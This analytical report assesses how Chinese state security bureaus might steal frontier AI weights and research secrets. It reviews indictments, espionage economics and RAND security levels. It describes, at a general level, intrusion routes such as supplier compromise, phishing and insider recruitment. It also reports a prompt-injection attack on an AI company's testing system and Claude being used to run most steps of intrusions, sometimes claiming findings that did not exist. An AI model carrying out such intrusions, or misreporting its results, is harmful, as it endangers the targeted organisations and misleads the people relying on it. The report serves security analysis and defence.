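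China would not learn much about how the developer made the model from distilling it or stealing its weights. The research secrets behind it may fit in a few documents, and distillers can't get them by asking the model questions.

Chinese officials could also learn from unpublished test results, months ahead, what the next American models will be able to do, and so how long China has to prepare. Breaking into one well-placed employee's email account might be enough to get them, so these results may give an intelligence service more value for its effort than anything else it could steal.

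### What earlier thefts achieved

The C919 airliner suggests that stolen designs can be slow to turn into products. When it carried its first paying passengers in May 2023, more than 13 years after the hacking of engine makers began, it still flew on a foreign engine. The thefts may have helped Chinese engineers develop their own engine faster, but outsiders can't measure that.

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that such disappointments are now normal because military technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, but modern China has struggled to build fighter jets that rival American ones. Engines are one example of the difficulty. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they point out that even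 a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. A factory may learn the shape of a part from a stolen drawing and still lack the experience to make thousands of them that reliable.

Others give theft more credit. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to the USCC, a US commission on China, attributes the improvement in Chinese weapons to the combination of better factories at home and foreign technology that China bought or stole. On this view, stolen technology is useful once a country can manufacture well enough to apply it.

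Examples like these can't show what would have happened without the theft. The best attempt to measure that is *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), which uses a database that East Germany's intelligence service, the Stasi, kept of what its informants in the West sent home. The paper tests whether East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, meaning how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

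They found that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War. An industry at 35 percent of the West German level, for example, would have been at about 30 percent. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. The benefit was particularly large in industries already close to the West German frontier.

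*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2017), a working-paper version of the study, gives somewhat different figures but more detail about how the spying worked. The database held 189,725 items, and about two-thirds of those that the economists could assign to an industry concerned computers, electronics and office equipment. State companies submitted wish lists. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered chip technology in 1988, and the Stasi recorded that this partly met his request. Xu Yanjun of the Jiangsu department similarly consulted aviation experts about what to collect.

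The overall effect in the working paper is modest. West Germany's average productivity lead over East Germany in 1989 was 189 percent, and without the spying it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. But in electronics the lead would have been 562 percent instead of 416. As a check, Glitz and Meyersson looked at West Germany's productivity gap with other developed countries, which the Stasi's spying should not have affected, and found no effect.

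Spying also seems to have reduced East Germany's own research. Judging by patents, the country did less of it in industries where it stole more. The historian Kristie Macrakis concluded from Stasi files that the whole programme was a failure, partly because the secrecy of spying conflicts with the openness that scientific work needs. Glitz and Meyersson found the same damage to domestic research but think the programme was worthwhile overall.

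East Germany is an imperfect guide to China. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists the main differences: East Germany had a planned economy and faced a much wider trade embargo, and spying has changed greatly since. Chinese AI companies can legally download, read and hire far more than an East German chip maker could, so each stolen secret should add less to what they already have. But East Germany relied more heavily on spying as the embargo tightened, and the United States is now tightening its limits on chips and access to models. China's AI companies are also close to the frontier, which is where stolen information helped East Germany most.

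The Gillis' argument applies to AI research secrets up to a point. A document about a training method may leave out the small decisions that made it work, and a team that has never trained a model of that size might struggle to repeat it. But Chinese developers do train very large models, so they are better placed to use a stolen method than China's engine makers were to use a stolen drawing. The argument hardly applies to weights. Unlike a drawing of an engine, a copy of a model's weights will do everything the original does, provided the thief has suitable software and enough chips to run it.

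### Chips

An intelligence service could afford many times the number of chips needed to run one copy of a frontier model. American developers don't publish the size of their largest models, but Z.AI designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. At one byte each, they take up 3 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 38 of them could hold the model, though a working system would need somewhat more.

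China's chip shortage mostly affects larger projects. Chinese companies have got around US export controls by renting American chips in other countries, and Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly decisive for Kimi K3 (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). A US rule from November 2026 requires a licence if an overseas data centre gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. That many chips would be very few for training a frontier model, but by the arithmetic above they could hold nearly 20 copies of a finished one.

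The MSS would probably run stolen weights on computers in China, including ones with Chinese chips, rather than in a foreign data centre. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that Z.AI served every request to one new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on Chinese-made chips during a test period. This is only modest evidence that such chips could run a stolen American model, which might be much larger and would probably need its software rewritten for different hardware.

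A company that wanted to sell a stolen model to millions of customers, or train it much further, would have a harder time. 陳 (2026), summarizing the Reuters report in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, says computing power inside China can't make up for what Moonshot stands to lose abroad. If Moonshot lacks the chips for its own next model, it would also struggle to run or train a stolen one at scale.

But the chip shortage also makes finished weights more valuable. A thief doesn't have to repeat the computing used to train them, which matters most to a country without enough chips to train its own. So export controls probably increase China's motive to steal weights while limiting what its companies could do with them. The controls do much less to limit an intelligence service that needs a model for only a few thousand officers.

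### How quickly a stolen model ages

If Chinese models trail the frontier by four to seven months, a model stolen on the day of its release will be better than anything in China for about that long. If it is stolen before release, the lead is longer by the time remaining until release. For a restricted model such as Mythos, the lead lasts until Chinese developers build something as good.

That period may be getting longer. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but people familiar with its plans told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. If American developers keep up their pace in the meantime, a stolen model will be worth more and stay useful for longer than it would have in July 2026.

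Even so, a country that relied on theft would have to keep stealing. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that because the Chinese distil American models "they can never get ahead of us", quoted in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). That is fair for a country that only copies, but Chinese companies also do their own research and could improve on what they copied.

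An intelligence service doesn't need to be ahead in AI to benefit from a stolen model. Half a year is a short time to build a business around the model, but long enough to search a great deal of software for flaws. Each flaw stays useful until someone fixes it, and a hacker who has used one to get into a network may keep that access after other models have caught up. How much the MSS would gain depends on how much better the stolen model was at this work than the best Chinese one. General comparisons put Chinese models a few months behind, but they don't show how large the difference is for this work.

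## Which of the bureaus' methods would work against an AI developer?

Most of the methods in the indictments rely on suppliers, internet-connected servers, email accounts and employees, which nearly every company has, including AI developers. Several of these methods could therefore plausibly get a bureau's hackers into some part of a developer's network. It's harder to say what they could take from there. In the recorded cases they mostly took mailboxes and shared files, which at an AI company would contain plenty of research secrets but probably not the model weights.

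### Suppliers

The Tianjin group began attacking managed service providers in about 2014. According to the US Department of Justice (2018), the hackers installed malware on a provider's computers, disguised as ordinary operating-system files, and stole administrators' passwords. They then used those passwords to log in remotely to clients' computers, much as the provider's own staff would. They could take over a client's computer without installing malware on it, so antivirus software there had little to find. They often moved a client's data through other clients' networks before sending it out, and then usually deleted the stolen files from the computers they had used, which made it harder to tell what they had taken.

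The Hubei group used a similar approach with its seven providers. The Justice Department gives the most detail about the one in California, where the hackers got into a backup server in about May 2017. They then reached at least 35 devices on the provider's network and spread malware to at least 15 of its customers' servers. Some of those customers were service providers themselves, and prosecutors don't say whether the hackers also reached those providers' customers.

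Some suppliers were useful in other ways. The testing laboratory that the Guangdong hackers broke into already had its clients' files, so they didn't need to enter the clients' networks. The Jiangsu hackers attacked an Australian registrar, a company that manages web addresses for its customers. In August 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, one of them sent another a news article about how a Syrian hacking group had broken into that registrar. In December the Jiangsu hackers got in by the same method and redirected web addresses belonging to the technology company in San Diego. Over the next six weeks they accessed about 40 of the technology company's computers. They had already put malware on its network more than a year before they attacked the registrar.

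Counting Yin and Zhou's group, which broke into a company that hosts email, hackers went through a supplier in at least five of the nine cases.

Frontier AI developers also rely on suppliers, though not quite the same ones. They rent much of their computing power from large cloud companies and pay contractors to write or check training data. Outside testers examine their models, sometimes before release. Much of their software builds on open-source code.

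A cloud host would be the most valuable of these suppliers to break into, because a developer's weights may be stored on its computers. But prosecutors don't describe a bureau's hackers breaking into any of the large cloud platforms, which presumably have far more security staff than the IT firms in the Tianjin and Hubei cases.

The nearest examples involve services that control who can log in. In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that hackers based in China had used one of its signing keys to forge logins to the email of about 25 organisations. In December 2024 the US Treasury said that hackers had reached its computers with a key stolen from BeyondTrust, which provided its remote technical support. Neither is good evidence about the bureaus, because Microsoft didn't name an agency and prosecutors link Yin to the Treasury break-in without mentioning the MSS. The Hubei group did get into a company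 that sells multi-factor authentication, but prosecutors don't say whether it used that access to reach the company's customers. An AI developer that lets one outside service control all its logins has the same weak point, although an intruder who got into employees' accounts would still have more to do to copy the weights.

Telecoms companies are also suppliers to AI developers. Dark Reading reports that the United States imposed sanctions on a Sichuan security company over break-ins at major American telecoms companies and internet providers. An AI developer can't do much to prevent such a break-in, but the hackers would probably learn more about whom its employees call than about how it trains models.

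Data contractors and outside testers are more likely targets, and the Guangdong break-in at the testing laboratory is a close precedent. A more recent criminal case suggests what an attacker might gain from them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Russian-speaking attacker had fed malicious instructions to an AI company's automated testing system and obtained its credentials, including keys for using several developers' models. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of getting access to an unreleased version of Claude.

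The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model, and all failed. The stolen keys only let the attacker send questions to models through their normal interfaces. Someone who steals such a key doesn't have the weights and is in much the same position as a distiller with a false account.

Anthropic also saw attackers steal keys from companies by attacking their installations of LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to AI models. Slipping malicious code into an open-source project itself would be more serious because it could reach all the project's users, but prosecutors don't describe this in any of the nine cases. The closest comparison is the 2020 case against APT41, which isn't one of the nine. In that case, prosecutors accused hackers of altering software companies' products to reach those companies' customers.

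### Known flaws and zero-days

The Guangdong hackers usually got in through flaws that were already public, or through insecure default settings that customers had never changed. The US Department of Justice (2020) describes one such flaw, in a program for building websites, which the software's maker fixed in September 2018. On October 20, Li Xiaoyu used it to get into a US government biomedical research agency in Maryland. On November 15 he tried it at Hanford, a Department of Energy site in Washington state, and failed. Prosecutors don't explain the failure, but by then Hanford had had about two months to install the fix.

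Victims now have much less time to install fixes. In the July 2024 *APT40 Advisory*, Australia's cyber security agency and its partners say they expect the Hainan group to use major new flaws within hours or days of someone publishing a working demonstration. A company that installs urgent fixes within a week would have been well ahead of Li in 2018 but could be too late to stop the Hainan group.

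The agencies say the same group still succeeds with flaws from as early as 2017, and regularly scans networks of interest for devices that nobody maintains any more. It prefers exploiting these weaknesses to methods that need someone to open an email, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese State Actor APT40 Exploits N-Day Vulnerabilities “Within Hours”*.

Exploiting known software flaws is probably the most transferable of the bureaus' methods, because it takes no special skill or new technique and AI developers run the same kinds of software as the victims in these cases. The advisory's examples include Microsoft's Exchange email server and Confluence, the note-sharing program on which Li apparently left his web shell at the British AI firm. A fast-growing company also sets up new servers constantly and can easily forget one. A forgotten server may contain nothing important, but it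 could also hold researchers' notes.

For a company that fixes known flaws quickly, zero-days are a bigger worry than known flaws because there is no fix to install. They appear much less often in the indictments, though. The Guangdong officer gave Li his browser zero-day only after Li had asked for help, and prosecutors don't say whether it worked. According to prosecutors, the officer also helped other hackers, who may have received such tools too.

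This arrangement makes it difficult to judge a contractor by its usual methods. Li mostly used a web shell that anyone could download, but an officer who thought a target was important enough could apparently give him a much better tool overnight. A developer that had studied Li's earlier break-ins might not have expected that. A frontier AI developer might well be important enough, although nobody has described a case in which an officer supplied a zero-day for use against a technology company.

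The Hubei group's zero-day was one part of a longer attack. In late 2016 the hackers got into a subsidiary of the Long Island defence contractor through an ordinary weakness in a form on its website. They then used the zero-day to gain administrator privileges and moved from the subsidiary into the parent company's main network. The contractor might have stopped them without knowing about the zero-day, by fixing the web form or separating the two networks more strictly.

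In early 2021, hackers broke into large numbers of Exchange servers through flaws that Microsoft hadn't fixed yet. An AI developer that ran its own Exchange server at the time could have been a victim even if no one at the MSS had heard of it.

Zero-days would work against any developer that uses the affected software. But the public cases suggest that hackers save them for particular problems or use them in large campaigns. Those cases don't show how many zero-days an ordinary bureau has.

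### Emails that map a target's home

When someone opened one of the Hubei group's tracking emails, it sent the hackers the person's location and internet address, what devices they used, and some information about their network. The Justice Department says the group used these details to attack home routers and other devices more directly, including those of senior officials and campaign staff.

The emails to officials' spouses in August and September 2018 were also meant to get the hackers into the family's router, so it didn't matter much who in the household opened them. In January 2021 the group used a commercial bulk-mail service to send more than 1,000 tracking emails to more than 400 accounts connected with the parliamentarians' group that criticised China. The hackers learned from the service who had opened a message and which browser and operating system that person used.

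Prosecutors describe the group reading personal email, such as the former Cabinet member's, but they don't say how many routers it got into or whether it ever moved from a home router to an employer's network.

The most important people at an AI developer are easy to find because many of them publish papers, speak at conferences and post online under their own names. Many also work from home some of the time. An employer can train its staff and monitor their work laptops, but it has no control over a spouse's phone or a home router. The SweetSpecter hackers similarly looked beyond work systems in 2024, when they wrote to the personal email accounts of OpenAI employees.

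A hacked router is less useful for stealing a company's files than for finding out about a person or reading messages in their private accounts. A work laptop normally encrypts what it sends to the company, so whoever controls the router can see when the laptop connects but not what it sends. Some email services also load pictures through their own servers, which hides the reader's location from the sender. The method could still expose a developer's work if researchers discuss it in private messages. Among the nine cases, only the Hubei bureau seems to use this method, so other bureaus may not.

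### Impersonation and stolen passwords

Deceptive emails are the most common method. The Tianjin hackers wrote to employees of a helicopter maker from an address that seemed to belong to a communications technology company, with a subject line about antenna problems on a military transport aircraft. The Jiangsu hackers created an email account on the server of Capstone, a gas-turbine maker, and sent themselves a test message from it. They later registered Capstone's web address with two letters swapped.

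The Hubei group pretended to be well-known Chinese dissidents when it wrote to other dissidents. In 2018 it made a fake download page for a common program, with a button that led to malware for Apple computers. In 2020 its emails to China experts led to a genuine antivirus program that installed normally while malware installed alongside it.

Hackers could pose as many kinds of people to deceive an AI developer's staff. The staff hear from job applicants, academics, customers, journalists and officials, many of whom have a good reason to send a file or a link. In the attempts described earlier, hackers posed as a confused ChatGPT user and an Anthropic employee. OpenAI says its controls blocked the first attempt, so even an ordinary-looking email can fail. But the hackers can write as often as they like, and to target an AI company they need to change only the story.

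Such emails are often meant to steal passwords. The Tianjin group used programs that recorded what victims typed. The Guangdong hackers installed software that collected passwords from victims' networks, then logged in as real employees. The US Department of Justice charged them with seven counts of identity theft over usernames and passwords from four companies. In April 2018 Li used a stolen password to get into a mechanical engineering company's mail server in Tokyo. In March 2020 he got into the same company's webmail with stolen credentials for a system account.

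Stolen passwords eventually stop working, though. In August 2019 Li tried three employees' passwords at a Virginia defence contractor he had broken into in 2015, and none worked. A password alone is also little use against an organisation that requires a second proof of identity, as i-Soon's hackers discovered at the Commerce Department. More elaborate fake login pages, like the one in the campaign against AI policy experts, can get around some kinds of second proof but not all. This method would therefore work against some accounts at some developers, but the hackers would have to try them to find out which.

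Prosecutors describe stolen passwords in the Tianjin and Guangdong cases, but not guessed ones. CrowdStrike didn't connect the password-spraying campaign it reported in 2026 to a bureau. Guessing also works best against accounts with weak passwords and no second login check, and a frontier developer should have few such accounts.

### Employees who helped

The Jiangsu department recruited two employees at the French engine maker's Suzhou office, neither of them an engine designer. Tian Xi was a product manager, and Gu Gen managed the office's IT and its security.

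According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an officer of the state security department met Tian at a restaurant in November 2013. Later that month the officer offered to bring him "the horse", a piece of malware, and suggested that Tian take his French colleagues out to dinner so that the officer could pretend to run into him there. In December the officer asked Tian three times whether he had installed the malware. On January 25, 2014, Tian infected a company laptop from a USB drive and texted the officer, "The horse was planted this morning."

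Gu was also useful because he knew what the company had noticed. In January he mentioned that the company was warning staff about a fake email from top management. The officer asked a colleague whether their hackers had written it, and the colleague replied that they had sent one pretending to come from network management. In February, American investigators told French officials that a computer at the company was contacting a suspicious web address. When the company asked Gu to look into the address, the officer told his colleague. A few hours later, one of the group deleted the address.

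This is the best evidence that a bureau combines recruitment with hacking, and both would be useful against an AI developer. A recruited employee can plant malware on a network that outsiders can't reach, and one who works in IT or security can tell the hackers when to hide. A company that worries only about researchers with access to the model weights would miss both kinds of helper.

But the department had an advantage in Suzhou, because its officers could meet the two men over dinner and the MSS has police powers in China that might make a refusal seem unwise. Most employees of American AI developers live outside China. A bureau would have to approach them when they travelled, as Xu Yanjun did with the aviation engineers he invited to give talks, or go through relatives in China or an intermediary abroad. Intelligence services normally use these methods, but they take longer and are riskier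 for the officer. Xu ended up in an American prison because he travelled to Belgium to meet a GE engineer.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding's theft from Google, the best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee, went differently. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that prosecutors dated the start of his thefts to three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to hire him. He took thousands of pages, including chip designs, about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large models, according to Business Today (2026). Prosecutors said its documents described plans to copy Google's computing platform and improve it for China's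 needs. He also applied for a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

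On August 20 the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions because the evidence didn't prove that Ding had intended or known that he would benefit the Chinese government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), which quotes the ruling, Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

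The trade-secret convictions stand. Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

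No public evidence connects Ding to the MSS, so his case can't be an example of how a bureau works. People who cite it as proof of Chinese state theft are relying on a verdict that the judge has partly overturned. But the case does show how much one employee can take. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding got thousands of pages out of Google. An employee could presumably do better if an intelligence officer told him which documents mattered.

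Careless thieves are more likely to end up in court, so Ding's case may make insiders look clumsier than they usually are. He took designs for chips and computing systems, and the indictments of the bureaus' hackers provide only an indirect precedent for the theft of such material. Prosecutors didn't accuse him of taking a model's weights.

### Attackers who use AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, and had got into a few of them. Claude carried out most of the steps, and people intervened mainly at a few important decisions. Claude sometimes claimed to have found things that it hadn't. Anthropic didn't name a bureau or say that the group worked for the MSS.

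Since then the approach has spread. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, used AI in this way, and that anyone can now download software that does much of the same job. The attacks still rely on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unfixed flaws, but they need less labour. Some break-ins took two or three hours, and single operators dealt with dozens of victims at once.

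In the supplier attacks, for example, the Hubei hackers used a Californian service provider to reach as many as seven of its customers. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into an online software provider, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and copied login tokens for more than 40 companies' accounts. Collecting the tokens took about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The comparison isn't exact, because the Hubei hackers had to enter each customer's network, while the criminals found much of what they wanted at the supplier. But a bureau's contractors could use the same tools.

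AI also makes it easier for hackers to recover from exposure. In April 2017 a security company published the web addresses that the Tianjin group was using, and the group soon switched to new addresses and versions of its malware. In 2026 a Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products couldn't detect it. Publishing a description of a group's tools may now gain defenders much less time than it did in 2017.

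The case most relevant to the bureaus involves the Hunan students and their colleagues, who probably worked from Changsha. The group targeted about 50 organisations and studied the networks of governments in Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. One of its automated systems searched for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Some of these may not be usable, but the group also developed working attacks on several kinds of network and security equipment.

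If the group's results are typical, contractors no longer have to ask an officer for zero-days. Zero-days also threaten the equipment that companies put between their networks and the internet. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking, so these skills may soon reach the kind of firm that sells to the bureaus.

Anthropic calls the Changsha operation espionage and says some of what the group collected matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it doesn't identify a sponsor. The extent of the group's work abroad is also unclear. Anthropic says all the group's hands-on break-ins were against victims inside China, but also describes the group retrieving citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. A state contractor that spends its time breaking into Chinese companies would be unusual, though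 the group could have been practising or making money on the side.

All this comes from what Anthropic can see of its own users. A bureau that ran an open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't appear in Anthropic's reports, so the fact that the reports don't mention the MSS isn't evidence that the ministry's hackers don't use AI. It would be surprising if they didn't. But no public case shows what the bureaus' hackers in particular can now do with AI.

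### Differences between the bureaus

No bureau in the public cases combined Jiangsu's use of insiders, Tianjin's access to service providers and Hubei's patience in pursuing a target's family. An opponent with all three would be a composite of the most impressive parts of each indictment.

The Guangdong hackers were two former classmates, one of whom researched victims while the other broke in. They used publicly available tools and several times failed to get back into companies they had robbed. The Hainan department was much more organised, with officers who, according to the US Department of Justice, managed hackers and linguists at several front companies. A programmer wrote malware for the Hubei group while working in the same place as an MSS officer, and in 2015 he ran a server that was in contact with at least 59 victims' computers. Even this group later used a pirated copy of a commercial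 security-testing program.

The Tianjin hackers worked in an office, mostly during business hours. In the Jiangsu case, officers ran the insiders and the hackers at the same time and sent their superiors same-day reports about the engine maker. Such an operation takes experience with human sources, which a contractor who learned hacking at university probably doesn't have.

Software spreads between groups more easily than this kind of experience. The Tianjin and Jiangsu hackers both used the malware PlugX, as did other Chinese groups, and officers and brokers can pass on zero-days. A developer should therefore expect any of the bureaus' hackers to try known flaws and deceptive emails, and some to have better tools than they have used before. It has less reason to expect that the next contractor to target it will also have recruited one of the developer's IT staff.

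### How well each method transfers

In the table below, "direct" means the bureaus' hackers have used the method and AI developers have much the same weak point. "Partial" means the method would help the hackers, but conditions at an AI developer differ or an important step is missing from the public cases. "Unproven" means no public document discussed here shows a bureau's hackers using the method, at least against a comparable system. The ratings cover reaching some valuable part of a developer's network or accounts. They don't cover moving weights out of the network or reflect how well a particular developer defends itself.

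| Method | Who used it in the nine cases | Transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into smaller suppliers | Tianjin, Hubei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Yin and Zhou | Direct | Data contractors and outside testers hold developers' material, as the testing laboratory held its clients' |
| Breaking into a large cloud host | Nobody | Unproven | It might lead to weights, but the known attacks on cloud services gave hackers email and documents, and no bureau has been tied to them |
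| Altering open-source software | Nobody | Unproven | Developers depend on such software; the APT41 charges describe something similar with commercial products |
| Using known flaws before the victim fixes them | Guangdong, Hainan | Direct | Developers use the same kinds of servers and programs |
| Zero-days | Hubei, Guangdong | Partial | They work on anyone with the affected software, but the supply is unknown and further steps are usually necessary |
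| Tracking emails and attacks on home devices | Hubei | Partial | Researchers are easy to find, but no case describes a move from a home router to an employer's network |
| Impersonation by email | Tianjin, Jiangsu, Hubei and others | Direct | Hackers have already tried it on OpenAI's staff, without success |
| Stolen passwords | Tianjin, Guangdong and others | Partial | They fail where the company requires a strong second proof of identity |
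| Guessing passwords | Nobody, in the indictments discussed here | Unproven | The large 2026 campaign has no public link to a bureau |
| Recruiting employees to help hackers | Jiangsu | Partial | Insiders would be very useful, but most of a developer's staff are outside China |
| Attacks run largely by AI | Nobody | Unproven | The methods clearly work, but Anthropic names no bureau |

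## How well are frontier developers defended against such an attacker?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep most criminals away from their model weights, but not a determined team from a state intelligence service. Outside assessors reportedly reached roughly this conclusion in 2026, and Anthropic concedes much of it. The companies could probably stop many of the bureaus' contractors, who work much like professional criminals, but probably not the best-organised bureau operations, which had zero-days, recruited insiders and years to work.

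### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for comparing developers' defences comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation, and described a security level to match each class. A developer at a given level should be able to stop most attackers of the matching class and of weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can put into one operation |
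|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person for a few days, with up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months, with up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking services on an ordinary operation | 100 people with varied skills for a year, with up to $10 million and state help such as legal cover |
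| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for several years, with up to $1 billion |

These figures make the classes look more precise than they are. RAND calls the classes thresholds along a continuum, and its scores for what each class can do are rounded averages of expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attack methods, and they sometimes disagreed significantly. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked for frontier AI companies.

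The scale also covers only the theft of weights. RAND deliberately left out source code, training data and model architecture, so a developer could reach level 4 and still lose its research secrets through a compromised email account.

### Where the bureaus' hackers would fall

The two Guangdong hackers fit somewhere between the second and third classes. They used public tools and mostly known flaws, as one professional with a small budget might, but there were two of them and they sometimes stayed in a network for months. Li also got a browser zero-day from his MSS officer, which makes the pair harder to classify because such a tool can cost far more than $10,000. A contractor with the right contact can therefore move up a class.

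i-Soon was much larger, but it divided its staff among many jobs, and its prices for inboxes put a typical job well within the third class's budget.

Level 3 defences should therefore stop most contractors most of the time, but they could still fail against repeated attempts. RAND's classes describe a single operation, and a contractor can try again whenever a new flaw appears. The Guangdong pair broke into hundreds of organisations and often went back to old victims.

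The Hubei and Jiangsu operations look more like the lower end of level 4. The Hubei group was large, wrote some of its own malware and operated for years, while the Jiangsu officers could combine hackers with insiders. Neither group is known to have spent $10 million on one victim, but both had the mixture of skills and official protection that separates level 4 attackers from criminals.

Nothing in the nine cases resembles the fifth class. The hackers reused other groups' malware, used pirated commercial software and sometimes failed to get in. What the bureaus have been caught doing justifies level 4, but not level 5. A developer may have other good reasons to aim for level 5, such as the value of a particular model or what China could do if it made stealing one a national priority.

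AI has also made RAND's head counts less reliable. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with Claude's help. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) says they did it as part of a bug-hunting programme. A break-in of this kind isn't a theft of weights, but three people with a good model may now be able to do what RAND's experts expected of a larger team in 2024. If so, a developer that hasn't changed its defences since then is less safe than its security level suggests.

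### What the 2026 assessments found

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters couldn't independently verify the story.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She considers that far too low to defend against an attacker like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, sees a mismatch between the risks the companies describe and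 what they spend on security.

Anthropic disputes how the newspaper described the assessments and says RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because outsiders can't see defences that a company keeps secret and may underrate its security. They may also overrate it by missing a weakness such as a forgotten server.

The objection matters less because Anthropic has admitted something similar. According to Faisal, its August 2026 risk report said that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 wasn't good enough. The company called sophisticated insiders and state hackers who combine several new zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard.

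Most of what the Guangdong hackers did, using known flaws and stolen passwords, falls under neither exclusion. But the Hubei group's use of a zero-day against a defence contractor in 2016 and the Jiangsu officers' recruitment of Gu Gen, the engine maker's IT manager, in 2014 both come close. Anthropic might not count a single zero-day as a chain, or Gu as a sophisticated insider, but a bureau that could do either then could plausibly do somewhat better now.

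The August admission is not evidence that Anthropic's defences got worse, because the company had already set itself a similar limit. In May 2025 it introduced stronger security measures, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule that some actions need two people's approval. It described these measures as a defence of model weights against non-state attackers.

Less is known about other companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies in general at roughly level 3, in line with the Financial Times report, but that doesn't show whether Google DeepMind or Meta, for example, is above or below average. Google may have an advantage because it has long run its own data centres and defended them against states, though that experience alone doesn't show what level it has reached.

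### Break-ins that didn't reach the weights

The known security failures at these companies mostly involve things that RAND's scale doesn't cover. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. That information could have been as valuable to an MSS bureau as anything the Guangdong hackers took from a drug company.

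In April 2026, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the first day of its limited release, through access the company had given a contractor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives further details of what is apparently the same incident. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights or customer data or got into its core networks.

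The company responded quickly once it noticed the access, but noticing took two weeks. An MSS officer with the same access could have spent that time asking one of the world's best hacking models to look for flaws, without stealing anything that RAND's security levels protect. The officer would have risked Anthropic reading the questions later.

Weights have leaked too, though not through hacking. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's Llama appeared online in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers, and a model from the French developer Mistral leaked in 2024 through a customer with early access. Both companies had given outsiders copies of the weights, so neither leak shows how well a frontier developer guards weights that it keeps to itself.

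### How long it takes to copy a model

The faster a thief can copy a model, the less its size protects it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte, and Z.AI's GLM-5.5 would take up about 3 terabytes. A thief could halve these sizes by storing each parameter in half a byte, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

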